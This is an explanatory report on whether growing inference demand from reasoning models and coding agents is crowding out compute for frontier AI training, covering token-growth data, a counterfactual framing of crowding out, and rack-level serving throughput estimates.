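# Inference demand from reasoning models and agents, and the compute left for frontier training

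## What an AI developer's chips are used for, and what crowding out means

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use specialised chips in data centres to build large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They also use such chips to run the finished models for customers. The industry calls the work these chips can do "compute". Engineers measure it in chips or arithmetic operations, accountants in money, and grid planners in electrical power.

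Since 2025, developers have sold more and more access to reasoning models and agents, which process far more text per request than earlier chatbots did, and some developers have run short of chips to serve them. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* opens with heavy users of Claude complaining in late March 2026 that they were reaching their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. Such shortages have led to a broader claim that serving users now takes compute that developers would otherwise have used to train their next models. This is called crowding out, a term from economics that usually describes government borrowing displacing private investment.

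### Tokens, training and inference

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 English words. Input tokens are the text that a user or program supplies, and output tokens are the text that the model generates.

Training produces a model by adjusting its weights, the very large set of numbers it consists of. Chips run text through the model again and again and change the weights so that its output improves. For a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, this can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Developers begin with pretraining on an enormous body of text, then do post-training, which shapes the model's behaviour and skills. Much post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which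 the model makes many attempts at a task, called rollouts, a program scores them, and the training makes the successful ones more likely.

Inference means running a trained model to produce output, whoever asks for it. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, describes its two stages in detail. In the prefill stage, the chips process all the input tokens in parallel and store intermediate results in memory. In the decoding stage, they generate the output one token at a time, and for every token they read the weights and the stored results from memory again. Kimi K2.6, an open model, has a trillion weights, and reading them once means moving about 500 gigabytes. Operators serve many users in one batch so that they can share each reading of the weights, but each request has its own stored results, which grow with its length. Prefill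 therefore tends to be limited by the chips' arithmetic speed, and decoding by their memory speed.

A reasoning model writes intermediate text, its reasoning trace, before it answers. OpenAI's models do not show users the trace as part of the answer, but chips still have to generate it, and OpenAI bills it as output. According to OpenAI's developer guide, a trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. OpenAI advises developers new to these models to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for the trace and answer together, enough for nearly 19,000 words, though the visible answer may be one line. Customers can raise or lower the number of reasoning tokens with an effort setting, which on some models runs from "none" to "max".

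An agent is a model that works through many steps on its own, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* describes agents as models that "autonomously direct their own processes and tool usage". After each step, the agent processes the record of the task so far again, including any files it has opened or error messages it has received, so the input keeps growing. Operators can store and reuse some of the processing of repeated input, which reduces the computation needed but doesn't eliminate it. In its model of typical requests, Epoch AI assumed 8,000 input tokens per 1,000 output tokens for general use, and 25,000 or 128,000 input tokens for agents.

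### Adding up unlike chips

Developers' fleets mix chips of several makes and generations, so analysts need a common unit to add them up. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) calculates it by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. The H100's peak is 1,979 trillion operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

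Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100 equivalents, Google DeepMind about 1.58 million and Anthropic about 1.19 million. These figures cover the chips each developer uses, whoever owns them; OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. The margins are wide even for OpenAI, which has published the most about its compute, including a figure of 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre power for that date. Its 90% interval runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

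H100e measures peak arithmetic speed, which no real workload reaches. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) calculate a training run's cost by dividing its operations by the speed the chips achieve, which is their peak speed times the fraction of it the run uses. This gives chip-hours, which they multiply by the hourly rent. An H100's peak is 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 30% of that peak, a hypothetical run of 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) would take about 9.4 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for 39 days. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $19 million.

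H100e is an even cruder unit for measuring serving. Memory speed limits decoding, so two fleets with the same H100e count can differ a good deal in serving capacity, the number of tokens per second they can produce from a given model.

### The four uses of a developer's compute

Newspapers tend to divide compute into training and inference. For the question of crowding out this is an awkward division, because developers do a lot of inference for their own purposes. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher who co-founded Epoch AI, told Scientific American that a better frame was compute for research and development against compute for serving. Splitting the research side further gives four uses:

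total compute = final training runs + experiments + internal inference + serving

A final training run produces a model that the developer releases. Experiments are the training that leads up to it: trials of new methods at small and medium scale, runs that fail, and models that the developer finishes but never releases. Internal inference is inference for the developer's own work, such as generating synthetic text to train on or running coding agents for its researchers. Serving is inference for outside users, whether or not they pay. Research compute covers all of these uses except serving.

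The equation is true by definition as long as every chip-hour is counted under exactly one heading, so a few unclear cases need a rule. Rollouts are technically inference, but those generated to post-train a released model count towards that model's final training run. Denain and Wu likewise include post-training in the cost of a run. An idle chip counts under the use the developer was holding it for.

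It is harder to classify the chips that cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft use to run a developer's models for their own customers. Epoch AI estimates that including or excluding these chips can change a developer's total by around 10 to 25%, and notes that the developer may be unable to reassign them to research. When measuring how much serving users reduces the compute available for research, the total should exclude chips that could never have been used for research.

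How much crowding out appears also depends on the period measured. User demand peaks when people are awake, while training runs around the clock. A developer could take chips from research every afternoon and return them every night, and the monthly totals would show much less disturbance than the hourly ones. The unit matters too, because experiments leave chips idle between jobs and during debugging, so their share of spending is larger than their share of operations performed.

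AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, divides compute differently, into pretraining, post-training, synthetic data, external deployment and internal deployment. It predicts that leading companies will shift compute away from pretraining and external deployment and towards the other three. Serving customers would therefore use a shrinking share of their chips, roughly the opposite of what the crowding-out claim assumes.

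Final runs are worth separating from the rest of research partly because they use a small share of its compute. Denain and Wu estimate that they took about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and about 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. A developer in OpenAI's position could lose a fifth of its research compute and still carry out the same final run, if it was willing to drop a fair number of experiments. The effect would show up later, because some methods would have gone untested. Evidence that training lost compute is therefore not enough to show that the next model will be smaller.

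### Crowding out as a comparison with a year that did not happen

Crowding out means that training gets less compute than it would have had if users had demanded less. The definition compares two versions of the same period: the one that took place, and one in which fewer people used the developer's products or used them less. Nobody can observe the weak-demand version, so every claim of crowding out contains an estimate of it, usually an unstated one. For research compute the definition comes to a subtraction:

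crowding out = research compute under weaker demand − actual research compute

A positive result means that user demand reduced the compute available for research, and a negative result means that demand increased it. An increase is possible because research compute is the developer's total compute multiplied by research's share of it. More users lower that share, but they may also raise the total, since their payments help to buy chips.

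Possible readings of "crowding out" can differ widely. For example, a hypothetical developer starts with 100 units of compute and uses 60 for research. A year later it has 400 units and uses 200 for research. Research's share of compute has fallen from 60% to 50%, although the amount it uses has more than tripled.

| Case | Total compute | Research share | Research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 60% | 60 |
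| Second year, as it happened | 400 | 50% | 200 |
| Second year, had the share stayed constant | 400 | 60% | 240 |
| Second year, under weaker demand | 250 | 60% | 150 |

Research compute grew to 3.3 times its earlier level, even though research's share fell from 60% to 50%. The falling share alone could suggest that serving is squeezing research. Research has 40 units (17%) less than the 240 it would have had at a constant share. But this comparison is flawed because it removes the additional users and assumes the developer would still have all the chips that those users may have paid for.

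Suppose the developer could have financed only 250 units if demand had been weaker. At its old share of 60%, research would have had 150 units, so the stronger demand added 50. Research lost 25 units because its share of the first 250 fell to 50%, but it gained 75 units, half of the 150 extra.

The result depends heavily on what is assumed about weak demand. If research had kept its old 60% share, it would have received the same 200 units from a weak-demand total of 333. Had investors been willing to finance 350 units regardless of sales, research would have had 210, so the actual 200 would reflect mild crowding out. The share is also uncertain. A developer with few customers might have given research 80% of its 250 units, which is also 200. The actual figures, 60 of 100 units and then 200 of 400, are therefore not enough to tell whether demand from users reduced or increased the compute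 available for research.

A falling share of a growing total is what people most often mistake for crowding out. At OpenAI, for example, total compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, while research's share of it fell to about half, according to Epoch AI's reading of reported figures.

When a developer caps usage or quietly switches people to a smaller model, demand for serving exceeds the supply it has set aside at the price it charges. Heim said in the Scientific American interview that companies would rather ration this way than raise prices. These limits don't show whether serving is crowding out research. The developer may have already moved every chip it could from research to serving and still need more, or it may have reserved chips for research and let users wait, in which case research is crowding out users.

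Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly rent of AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. A developer with a fixed budget can then rent about 23% less, and its research may well shrink. But its serving may shrink in the same proportion, and the price rise may be due to a rival's purchases or a shortage of memory chips. Higher rents count as crowding out only to the extent that users' demand caused them. Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause of the tight market, but both companies rent chips for research as well as for serving, so users' demand cannot account for all of their purchases.

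Finally, a developer may prefer to train less. Training and inference are partial substitutes, because a developer can often reach the same performance by training a model for longer or by letting a less trained model do more work on each answer. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* derives the best split for a simple case. If β orders of magnitude of extra training compute save α orders of magnitude of inference compute, the developer should spend a fraction α/(α + β) of its compute on training and β/(α + β) on inference. If a tenfold increase in training compute cuts inference compute tenfold, the best split is half and half. If it cuts inference compute a hundredfold (α = 2, β = 1), training should get two thirds. If a developer reduced research from 60% to 50% of its compute because it had revised its estimate of this tradeoff, that would be a choice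 rather than the result of a shortage.

The same trade-off implies that heavier demand is a reason to train more, which fits poorly with the crowding-out story. The more a developer expects people to use a model, the more it gains from extra training that reduces the compute needed for each answer. In the even case, if the developer wants a given level of performance for the least total compute, four times the usage justifies twice the training compute. This analysis is simplified and leaves out experiments.

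### The argument in five premises

People who say that users are taking compute from frontier training seldom spell out the steps. Written out, the argument needs five premises:

1. Demand for tokens grows faster than serving capacity.
2. Developers cannot add capacity fast enough to close the gap.
3. The same chips can either serve users or train models.
4. When both uses want the same chip, developers favour the users.
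5. The compute that remains is less than the next frontier training run needs.

If all five hold, user demand limits the size of the next training run. But the argument takes the developer's total number of chips as given, so it leaves out any chips the developer adds with revenue from users.

Token counts alone don't show whether demand is outgrowing capacity, because some tokens take far more compute to produce than others. Epoch AI found that its proxies for token demand, including the number of tokens Google processes, were growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. It warned that it did not know the size of the models producing those tokens. If the compute used per token is falling about threefold a year on average, because models are getting smaller or more efficient, demand for compute is growing about as fast as capacity.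 Other evidence that demand is not outgrowing capacity would be idle serving chips, or developers lifting their usage limits and cutting prices without running short of compute again.

Whether capacity can catch up depends partly on factories. Heim describes makers of chips, memory and gas turbines that cannot multiply their output on request, or will not risk it. A single developer can still grow by taking a larger share of the compute that already exists. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100e that Elon Musk's xAI had built for itself. That is a quarter of the fleet that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic had a few months earlier. If a developer made several such deals and the chips entered service soon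 after signing, the premise that capacity cannot catch up would be false for that developer, even if the world as a whole remained short of compute.

Some of the shortage is also deliberate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much compute, and has signalled that he would rather lose some customers for a time than overbuy, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). A developer that orders cautiously and then runs short is limited by its own financial decision. In the months before new chips arrive, this may affect research in the same way as an unavoidable shortage, but over two or three years the developer could have chosen to order more.

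Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing describes a software layer, developed over years, that places workloads on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Such software makes it easier to move chips between serving users and training models, but a developer may still be unable to assemble a frontier training run from whatever chips its users leave free. The premise that the chips are interchangeable would fail if most serving took place on chips that research could not use, either because a contract ties them to a cloud company's customers or because they sit in sites too small or too poorly connected for a large run. Serving and training would then still compete for the money developers use to buy new chips, but not for the chips already running.

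The premise that developers favour users concerns the marginal chip, the next one that could go to either serving users or training, and it is the hardest premise to check from outside. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs. This is consistent with putting users first, but equally consistent with just saving money, since a training job that waits until night may lose only a few hours.

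Heim once argued that research and deployment continually compete for compute inside leading companies, so more for research means less for deployment. A commenter on the newsletter ChinaTalk replied that research teams get budgets fixed in advance and keep enough experiments queued to use them up, so compute does not shift so easily between the two uses. The commenter gave no evidence, and the two uses would still compete when the budget is set. But the reply suggests a way to tell which use a developer favours when demand surges. If its research allocation holds steady while its limits on users tighten, it is favouring research. If the allocation shrinks, or the surge makes the next research budget lower than planned, it is favouring users.

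Testing the last premise, that too little compute remains for the next run, requires estimates of the research compute available over the months the run would last and of the compute the run needs. Epoch AI notes that a developer with a million H100e could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at the same time. This is weak reassurance, because GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the runs now planned are much larger. But final runs have taken only a small part of research compute, so a developer can cut a good deal of its other research computing before it must shrink the run itself. An estimate that put the remaining compute well above what the planned run needs would refute the premise. Crowding out could still reduce experiments and internal inference, in which case the next model would be the planned size but would arrive later or improve less than it might have.

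## How reasoning and agents raised the number of tokens served

The first premise of the crowding-out argument is that demand for tokens grows faster than the capacity to serve them. Demand depends on how many people use the models and on how much text each piece of their work involves:

tokens = users × tasks per user × calls per task × (tokens read per call + tokens written per call)

A call is one request to a model and the output the model returns. Reasoning models raised the number of tokens written per call. Agents raised the number of calls per task. They also raised the number of tokens read per call, because the model rereads the record of the task so far each time.

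### Longer answers, more calls and longer inputs

Some of the best public measurements come from OpenRouter, a company that routes its customers' requests to hundreds of models and logs their lengths. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed the logs of billions of requests, totalling more than 100 trillion tokens. They could see lengths and timings but not the text. The average output, including any reasoning trace, grew from about 150 tokens in early 2024 to about 400 in late 2025, an increase they attribute mostly to reasoning.

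That rise is smaller than the one described in Interconnects, a newsletter about language models, where answers went from hundreds of tokens to sometimes tens of thousands. The two accounts can both be true because OpenRouter's average mixes hard problems with trivial ones, and an agent's typical call produces only a short command. Reasoning models handled almost none of the platform's tokens at the start of 2025 and more than half by the end of the year, but this share includes input tokens, so it does not measure the reasoning traces alone.

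Neither source follows a fixed task from one model to the next, so the usage data don't show whether traces for a given task are getting longer or shorter. A newer model may well solve the same problem with a shorter trace while its users move on to harder problems that need longer ones, and a platform-wide average can't separate the two effects. Separating them would take an experiment that gives successive models the same problems at the same effort setting and counts the tokens.

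The evidence on calls per task is indirect too. OpenRouter labels each customer key, the credential a program uses to send requests, as human, agentic or mixed, based on how often the key calls tools, how many turns its conversations have and how quickly its requests follow one another. Agentic keys used more tokens than human ones for the first time on February 6, 2026, and about seven times as many by the end of September, according to OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026). In October they accounted for 76% of all tokens on the platform, up from 8% a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026).

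Inputs grew more than outputs. Aubakirova and colleagues found that the average request went from about 1,500 input tokens to over 6,000. Programming drove nearly all of this growth. Requests involving code routinely exceeded 20,000 input tokens, while other requests stayed short and changed little.

### A coding task beside a chatbot question

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug. The first call to the model contains 10,500 tokens: the agent's instructions, descriptions of its tools, the request and a few files. The model writes 400 tokens, some of them reasoning and the rest a command to run a test. The test returns 600 tokens of error messages. The second call contains all of this, 11,500 tokens in total. If each step adds another 1,000 tokens, the thirtieth call contains 39,500.

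The input averages 25,000 tokens over the 30 calls, which is Epoch AI's figure for a typical agentic coding request. The 400 output tokens are OpenRouter's average for late 2025. The number of calls and the growth per call are assumptions. The chatbot question below uses the average lengths that OpenRouter recorded before reasoning models spread. The middle column shows the same question put to a reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens, which is within the range Interconnects gives.

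| | Chatbot question | Question with long reasoning | Coding task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 1 | 1 | 30 |
| Input per call | 1,500 | 1,500 | 25,000 on average |
| Output per call | 150 | 10,000 | 400 |
| New input | 1,500 | 1,500 | 39,500 |
| Reread input | 0 | 0 | 710,500 |
| Total output | 150 | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| All tokens | 1,650 | 11,500 | 762,000 |

The coding task takes about 460 times as many tokens as the chatbot question. Output per call is 2.7 times as large, but there are 30 times as many calls, and each has about 17 times as much input. Rereading makes up 93% of the total and output less than 2%. OpenRouter measured similar proportions in September 2026, when cached input, which the provider had already processed and stored, made up just under 90% of agentic tokens and output about 1%. Output made up about 12% of tokens for human users.

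Rereading also makes long tasks disproportionately heavy. With an opening input of c tokens that grows by g tokens per call, an agent that makes n calls reads

nc + gn(n − 1)/2

tokens in total. The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. If the agent above needed 60 calls instead of 30, it would read 2.4 million tokens instead of 750,000, more than three times as many for twice the number of steps. Software that summarises or drops old parts of the record can slow this growth.

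Raw token counts, though, overstate the work that agents added and understate the work that reasoning added, because a reread token takes much less compute to process than a new one, and an output token takes more. With illustrative weights of 1 for a new input token, 0.1 for a reread token and 5 for an output token, the chatbot question comes to 2,250 units of work, the long-reasoning question to 51,500 and the coding task to about 170,500. The coding task therefore takes 76 times as much work as the chatbot question, although it uses 460 times as many tokens. The long-reasoning question takes 23 times as much work as the chatbot question but uses only seven times as many tokens.

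### What the published counts show

Google has reported the tokens it processes across all its products since 2024. The latest total is in *I/O 2026* (2026), the keynote of its annual developer conference. Alphabet, Google's parent company, also reports traffic on the API that outside developers use to access its models, and Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) compiles those figures by quarter. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) gives OpenRouter's weekly volume. The only worldwide figure is an estimate by the research firm Exponential View, which Epoch AI cites.

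| Series | Earlier | Latest | Growth in a year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all products, per month | about 480 trillion (May 2025) | over 3.2 quadrillion (May 2026) | 7-fold | Google |
| Google, model API, per minute | 7 billion (third quarter of 2025) | nearly 32 billion (third quarter of 2026) | 4.6-fold | Rijo |
| OpenRouter, per week | 7.18 trillion (November 2025) | 210 trillion (November 2026) | 29-fold | Yicai Global |
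| All providers, per quarter | – | about 40 quadrillion (early 2026) | about 10-fold | Epoch AI |

Google's total is the longest series, and its growth has slowed. It rose about 49-fold in the year to May 2025, from 9.7 trillion tokens a month, and 7-fold in the following year. In its third-quarter results, Google (2025) reported 980 trillion tokens for July 2025 and over 1.3 quadrillion for October. From October to May 2026 the total grew about 2.5-fold. That is a little under fivefold a year, about half of the tenfold growth that Epoch AI used as its rough figure for demand.

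Google's total also covers everything its models do, including the summaries at the top of search results, which many people get without asking for an AI answer. In May 2026 the API was processing about 19 billion tokens a minute, or roughly 0.8 quadrillion a month. If Google's total includes that traffic, about three quarters of its tokens came from outside the API, presumably mostly from its own products. API traffic is a better measure of demand from paying developers, and its growth was still accelerating slightly in the autumn of 2026, when traffic rose 40% over the previous quarter.

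OpenRouter's growth is the sharpest. In October 2026 it processed 790 trillion tokens, nearly eight times the roughly 100 trillion that Aubakirova and colleagues had studied less than a year before. Its customers are mostly programmers, who adopted agents early and can switch to a new or cheaper model almost at once. Yicai Global notes that the count excludes requests sent directly to a developer, through a cloud company or through consumer apps. These are the main ways people use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

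Exponential View's estimate of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter comes to about 5 billion a second, four times Google's rate. To cover the whole industry, Exponential View's analysts modeled the finances of more than 1,000 firms, traced revenue to company filings and removed double-counted payments, according to Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy*. They also estimated that customers paid $30 billion for generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, according to DeLong's *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*. That averages about 75 cents per million tokens. Epoch AI quotes $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6, which is much cheaper than the leading closed models. Most of the world's tokens must therefore be free to the user, cached, plain input or generated by small models.

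### More users, or more tokens for each user

Growth in users explains only part of the increase. The Gemini app went from 650 million monthly users to more than a billion in the year that Google's API traffic grew 4.6-fold. App users and API customers are different groups, so the two growth figures can't be compared directly, but if the number of API customers had also grown by 54%, the average customer would be using about three times as many tokens as before.

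OpenRouter's data allow a rough estimate of how much of the growth came from agents. Its weekly volume in November 2025 implies about 30 trillion tokens a month. If the total was similar in October 2025, when agentic keys accounted for 8% of it, those keys used about 2.4 trillion tokens that month. A year later they used 600 trillion. All other keys together went from about 28 trillion to 190 trillion. Agentic keys therefore grew about 250-fold and the rest about sevenfold, and agents account for nearly four fifths of the total increase. Some of the agentic growth is reclassification, because a customer who moves from chatting to running agents changes category. The figures also don't show how many people use the keys, because one programmer can run dozens of agents at the same time.

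Alderson, a software engineer, recalls using 5,000 to 10,000 tokens a day in the early months of ChatGPT and estimates a 50-fold increase over about three years. That would be at most 500,000 tokens a day, but Alderson also describes agents using "millions upon millions", so the true increase may be larger.

Use per person is easier to estimate for a workforce of known size. In early 2026 a Meta employee set up an internal leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's model Claude, to track the token use of the company's more than 85,000 employees (Munis 2026, *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*). They used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard*. That averages about 700 million tokens per employee, or 23.5 million a day, which is thousands of times what Alderson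 used as an early ChatGPT user. Use was very uneven, with the top user alone accounting for 281 billion tokens, about 400 times the average.

Meta's figure is also a poor guide to what other companies would use, because the ranking rewarded waste. The Decoder reports that some employees left agents running for hours to pad their numbers. One of Epoch AI's estimates of potential demand extrapolates from Meta to all the world's programmers, so it includes this padding.

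### How much of the growth is cheap tokens

Each of these series combines different kinds of tokens, and most of the differences between these kinds mean that computing work grew more slowly than the number of tokens.

Caching is the largest of them. The cached share of agentic tokens on OpenRouter rose from about 60% in January 2026 to nearly 90% in September, so the share that chips had to process in full fell from around 40% to just over 10%. If agentic tokens grew 40-fold during such a shift, the number processed in full grew only about 10-fold. The shift may partly reflect longer tasks with more rereading, and partly providers storing more of what they used to recompute. Estimates of output also depend on the assumed ratio of input to output tokens. Epoch AI converted Meta's total into about a million output tokens per employee per day by assuming one output token for every 25 input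 tokens. At the 1% output share that OpenRouter measured for agents, the figure would be about 235,000.

Cached tokens still occupy memory for as long as the agent might need them. Alderson points out that caching therefore puts the most pressure on memory, which was already in short supply.

The mix of models has also changed. In the week to November 22, 2026, a single DeepSeek model, V4.1-Flash-1017, processed 65 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens. It and three other Chinese models processed about half of the total. All four have "Flash" in their names, which developers commonly use for their smaller, faster models. One of them, Tencent's Hy4 Flash, has 224 billion weights and uses 12 billion of them at a time, according to Tencent in EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). Kimi K2.6, by comparison, has a trillion weights. The three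 American models in that week's top nine processed a combined 19 trillion tokens.

This matters a good deal for whether inference crowds out training. OpenAI and Anthropic do not serve DeepSeek's models, so the fastest-growing published series consists largely of work that does not run on their chips. Google's API traffic is closer to what a frontier developer has to serve, and it grew less than a sixth as much.

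Free use inflates OpenRouter's token counts more in some weeks than in others. In August 2026 the platform's weekly volume rose by 18 trillion tokens, and nearly 60% of the increase came from Ox Alpha, an anonymous model that had been online for three days and was free for a limited time. These figures come from *周Token消耗榜* ("weekly token consumption ranking") in the Chinese column 未来科技界 (2026). But free use does not explain the growth over the year. Paid tokens on OpenRouter grew 44-fold between the weeks of January 5 and November 16, while total volume, including free models, grew about 33-fold over nearly the same period.

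Customer spending is a useful check on these counts. OpenRouter's customers spent 7.6 times as much in the November week as in the January one, far less than the 44-fold rise in tokens, because the average price per token fell by 83%. If prices moved in line with the computing work behind each token, total computing work also grew about 7.6-fold, still a large rise for ten months. But prices can also fall because providers accept thinner margins, in which case the work grew by more than spending did, or because chips and software improve.

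By November, paid tokens were up 39% over the latest four weeks compared with the four weeks before, but spending had roughly stopped growing. Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, takes this as a sign that cheaper tokens no longer bring in more revenue, and says that the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly use responds to price, is approaching zero. OpenRouter's own figure for the fourth quarter was 1.2, down from 5.5 in the second. At an elasticity of 1, extra use exactly offsets the lower price and spending stays flat, so OpenRouter's figures show customers still responding strongly to lower prices, but no longer strongly enough to raise their total bill by much.

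Demand on the leading developers may still be growing even though spending on one platform is flat. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, asked large companies about reports that they had encouraged "tokenmaxxing" (using as many tokens as possible) in early 2026 and had since begun to ration their budgets. It concluded that the heaviest customers, who bring in most of the developers' revenue, were very unlikely to cut back before the end of the year. It estimated that even Meta, using 70 trillion tokens a month in February, made up only 3 to 5% of Anthropic's business.

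## How many chips those tokens need, and whether supply keeps up

The number of chips needed to process a given number of tokens depends on how long a chip works on each token, which varies with the model, the length of the request and how many requests the chip handles together. In May 2026 Epoch AI worked through in detail the case of Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips connected so closely that they can work as one machine. Each request in this case has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

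### Reading the input and writing the output

The rack can perform 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second and move 576 terabytes per second between its memory and processors. For each stage of a request, Epoch AI calculates how long the arithmetic and the data movement would each take, and uses the longer time.

Prefill, the reading of the input, is mostly arithmetic. Kimi K2.6 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its weights, 32 billion, for each token. Each weight takes one multiplication and one addition, so a token needs 64 billion operations and the whole input needs about 510 trillion. The rack performs these in 0.7 milliseconds. Attention, the part of the calculation that relates each token to the ones before it, brings the total time to about 1 millisecond.

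During prefill, the chips store intermediate results in the KV cache, named after the "keys" and "values" it contains. The cache lets the model relate a new token to all the earlier ones without processing them again. It takes up about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens.

Decoding, which generates the output, spends most of its time reading data. For every new token, the rack has to read all 500 gigabytes of weights, which takes 0.868 milliseconds, or 868 milliseconds for the whole answer. It also has to read the request's KV cache each time, but the cache is much smaller and adds only 0.5 milliseconds over the whole answer. The arithmetic takes even less time, because each step processes a single token.

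For a request running alone on the rack, processing the input would therefore take about 1 millisecond and generating the output nearly 870 milliseconds, even though the request has eight times as many input tokens as output tokens.

### Why operators serve hundreds of users at once

Nearly all of that time is spent reading weights, and all the requests in a batch can share each read. Decoding a batch of B requests takes 868 + 0.5B milliseconds, so each request after the first adds only half a millisecond.

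Operators save more time with a technique called chunked prefill. During decoding the arithmetic units are mostly idle, so the operator cuts newly arrived inputs into chunks and processes them in the gaps. The time for a batch is then the larger of its total arithmetic and its total data traffic:

time per batch ≈ max(1.5B, 869 + 0.5B) milliseconds

The 1.5 is 1 millisecond of prefill arithmetic plus 0.5 of decoding arithmetic for each request. The formula gives these results:

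| Requests in the batch | Arithmetic (ms) | Data traffic (ms) | Output tokens per second, whole rack | Output tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 | 919 | 109,000 | 1,088 |
| 400 | 600 | 1,069 | 374,000 | 935 |
| 870 | 1,305 | 1,304 | 667,000 | 766 |
| 2,000 | 3,000 | 1,869 | 667,000 | 333 |

Up to about 870 requests, a bigger batch lets the rack produce many more tokens while slowing each user only a little. Beyond that, the arithmetic units are fully occupied, so adding requests makes everyone wait longer without increasing total output.

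Epoch AI rounded these coefficients, so the best batch size is approximate. It gives the decoding arithmetic as 0.3 milliseconds per request in one place but uses 0.5 in the combined formula. With 0.3, the best batch would be nearer 1,090. Longer inputs change the best batch size far more, reducing it to about 130 at 25,000 input tokens. The arithmetic for attention grows with the square of the input's length, so it fills the rack's capacity much sooner.

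In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Each correct prediction saves the large model a pass, and so a read of its weights. Epoch AI estimates that this makes decoding about three times as fast, but the whole request only 1.6 to 2 times as fast, because prefill doesn't speed up. The technique helps only while memory speed is the limit, so it gives no speedup at the best batch size, where arithmetic is also at its limit.

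Epoch AI left out an important feature of agents, which is that they mostly reread text the chips have already processed and stored. It treated every request as new, with its whole input still to be processed. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) write in *AgentX*, a report on SemiAnalysis's benchmark for agents, that long, multi-step tasks now dominate traffic on commercial AI services, and that over 95% of the input for these tasks is already stored in the KV cache. The benchmark replays real coding sessions that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, agreed to share. According to SemiAnalysis's *AgentX Methodology and Datasets*, the published records contain no prompts or code, only the requests' lengths, their timing and how much text they reuse.

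Reusing cached input shifts the bottleneck from arithmetic to memory. For a request with 25,000 new input tokens, the arithmetic on the weights takes about 2.2 milliseconds, and attention adds more. If 95% of the tokens are cached, the arithmetic on the weights takes about 0.1 milliseconds. But the rack still has to read the long KV cache for each token it writes, which takes about 1.5 milliseconds in total over the answer. Agents therefore need less chip time than Epoch AI's formulas imply, and they depend more on memory.

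They also take up memory between steps, while a test runs or a web page loads. The rack has 13.4 terabytes of memory. Once the weights are loaded, it has room for about 46,000 KV caches of 8,000 tokens, but only about 2,900 of 128,000 tokens. An operator that runs out of room must move caches to slower storage, or delete them and repeat the prefill later.

### From one rack to the world's chips

Real racks are slower than the formulas suggest. In the table above, users get hundreds of tokens per second, but spot checks by Epoch AI found 30 to 60 for the leading commercial models.

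To correct for this, Epoch AI used measurements from InferenceX, a benchmark that SemiAnalysis runs on many chips and serving programs. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes the benchmark as independent and reproducible. Epoch AI fitted three corrections to 111 runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to share K2.6's architecture. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed, with a 5-millisecond delay at every decoding step.

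The uncorrected formulas overestimated the measured speeds fivefold on average. The error was smaller in the fastest runs, so the correction lowers the estimate for a full rack only from 640,000 output tokens per second to 400,000. The corrected estimate is still an extrapolation, because the largest runs used systems much smaller than a 72-chip rack.

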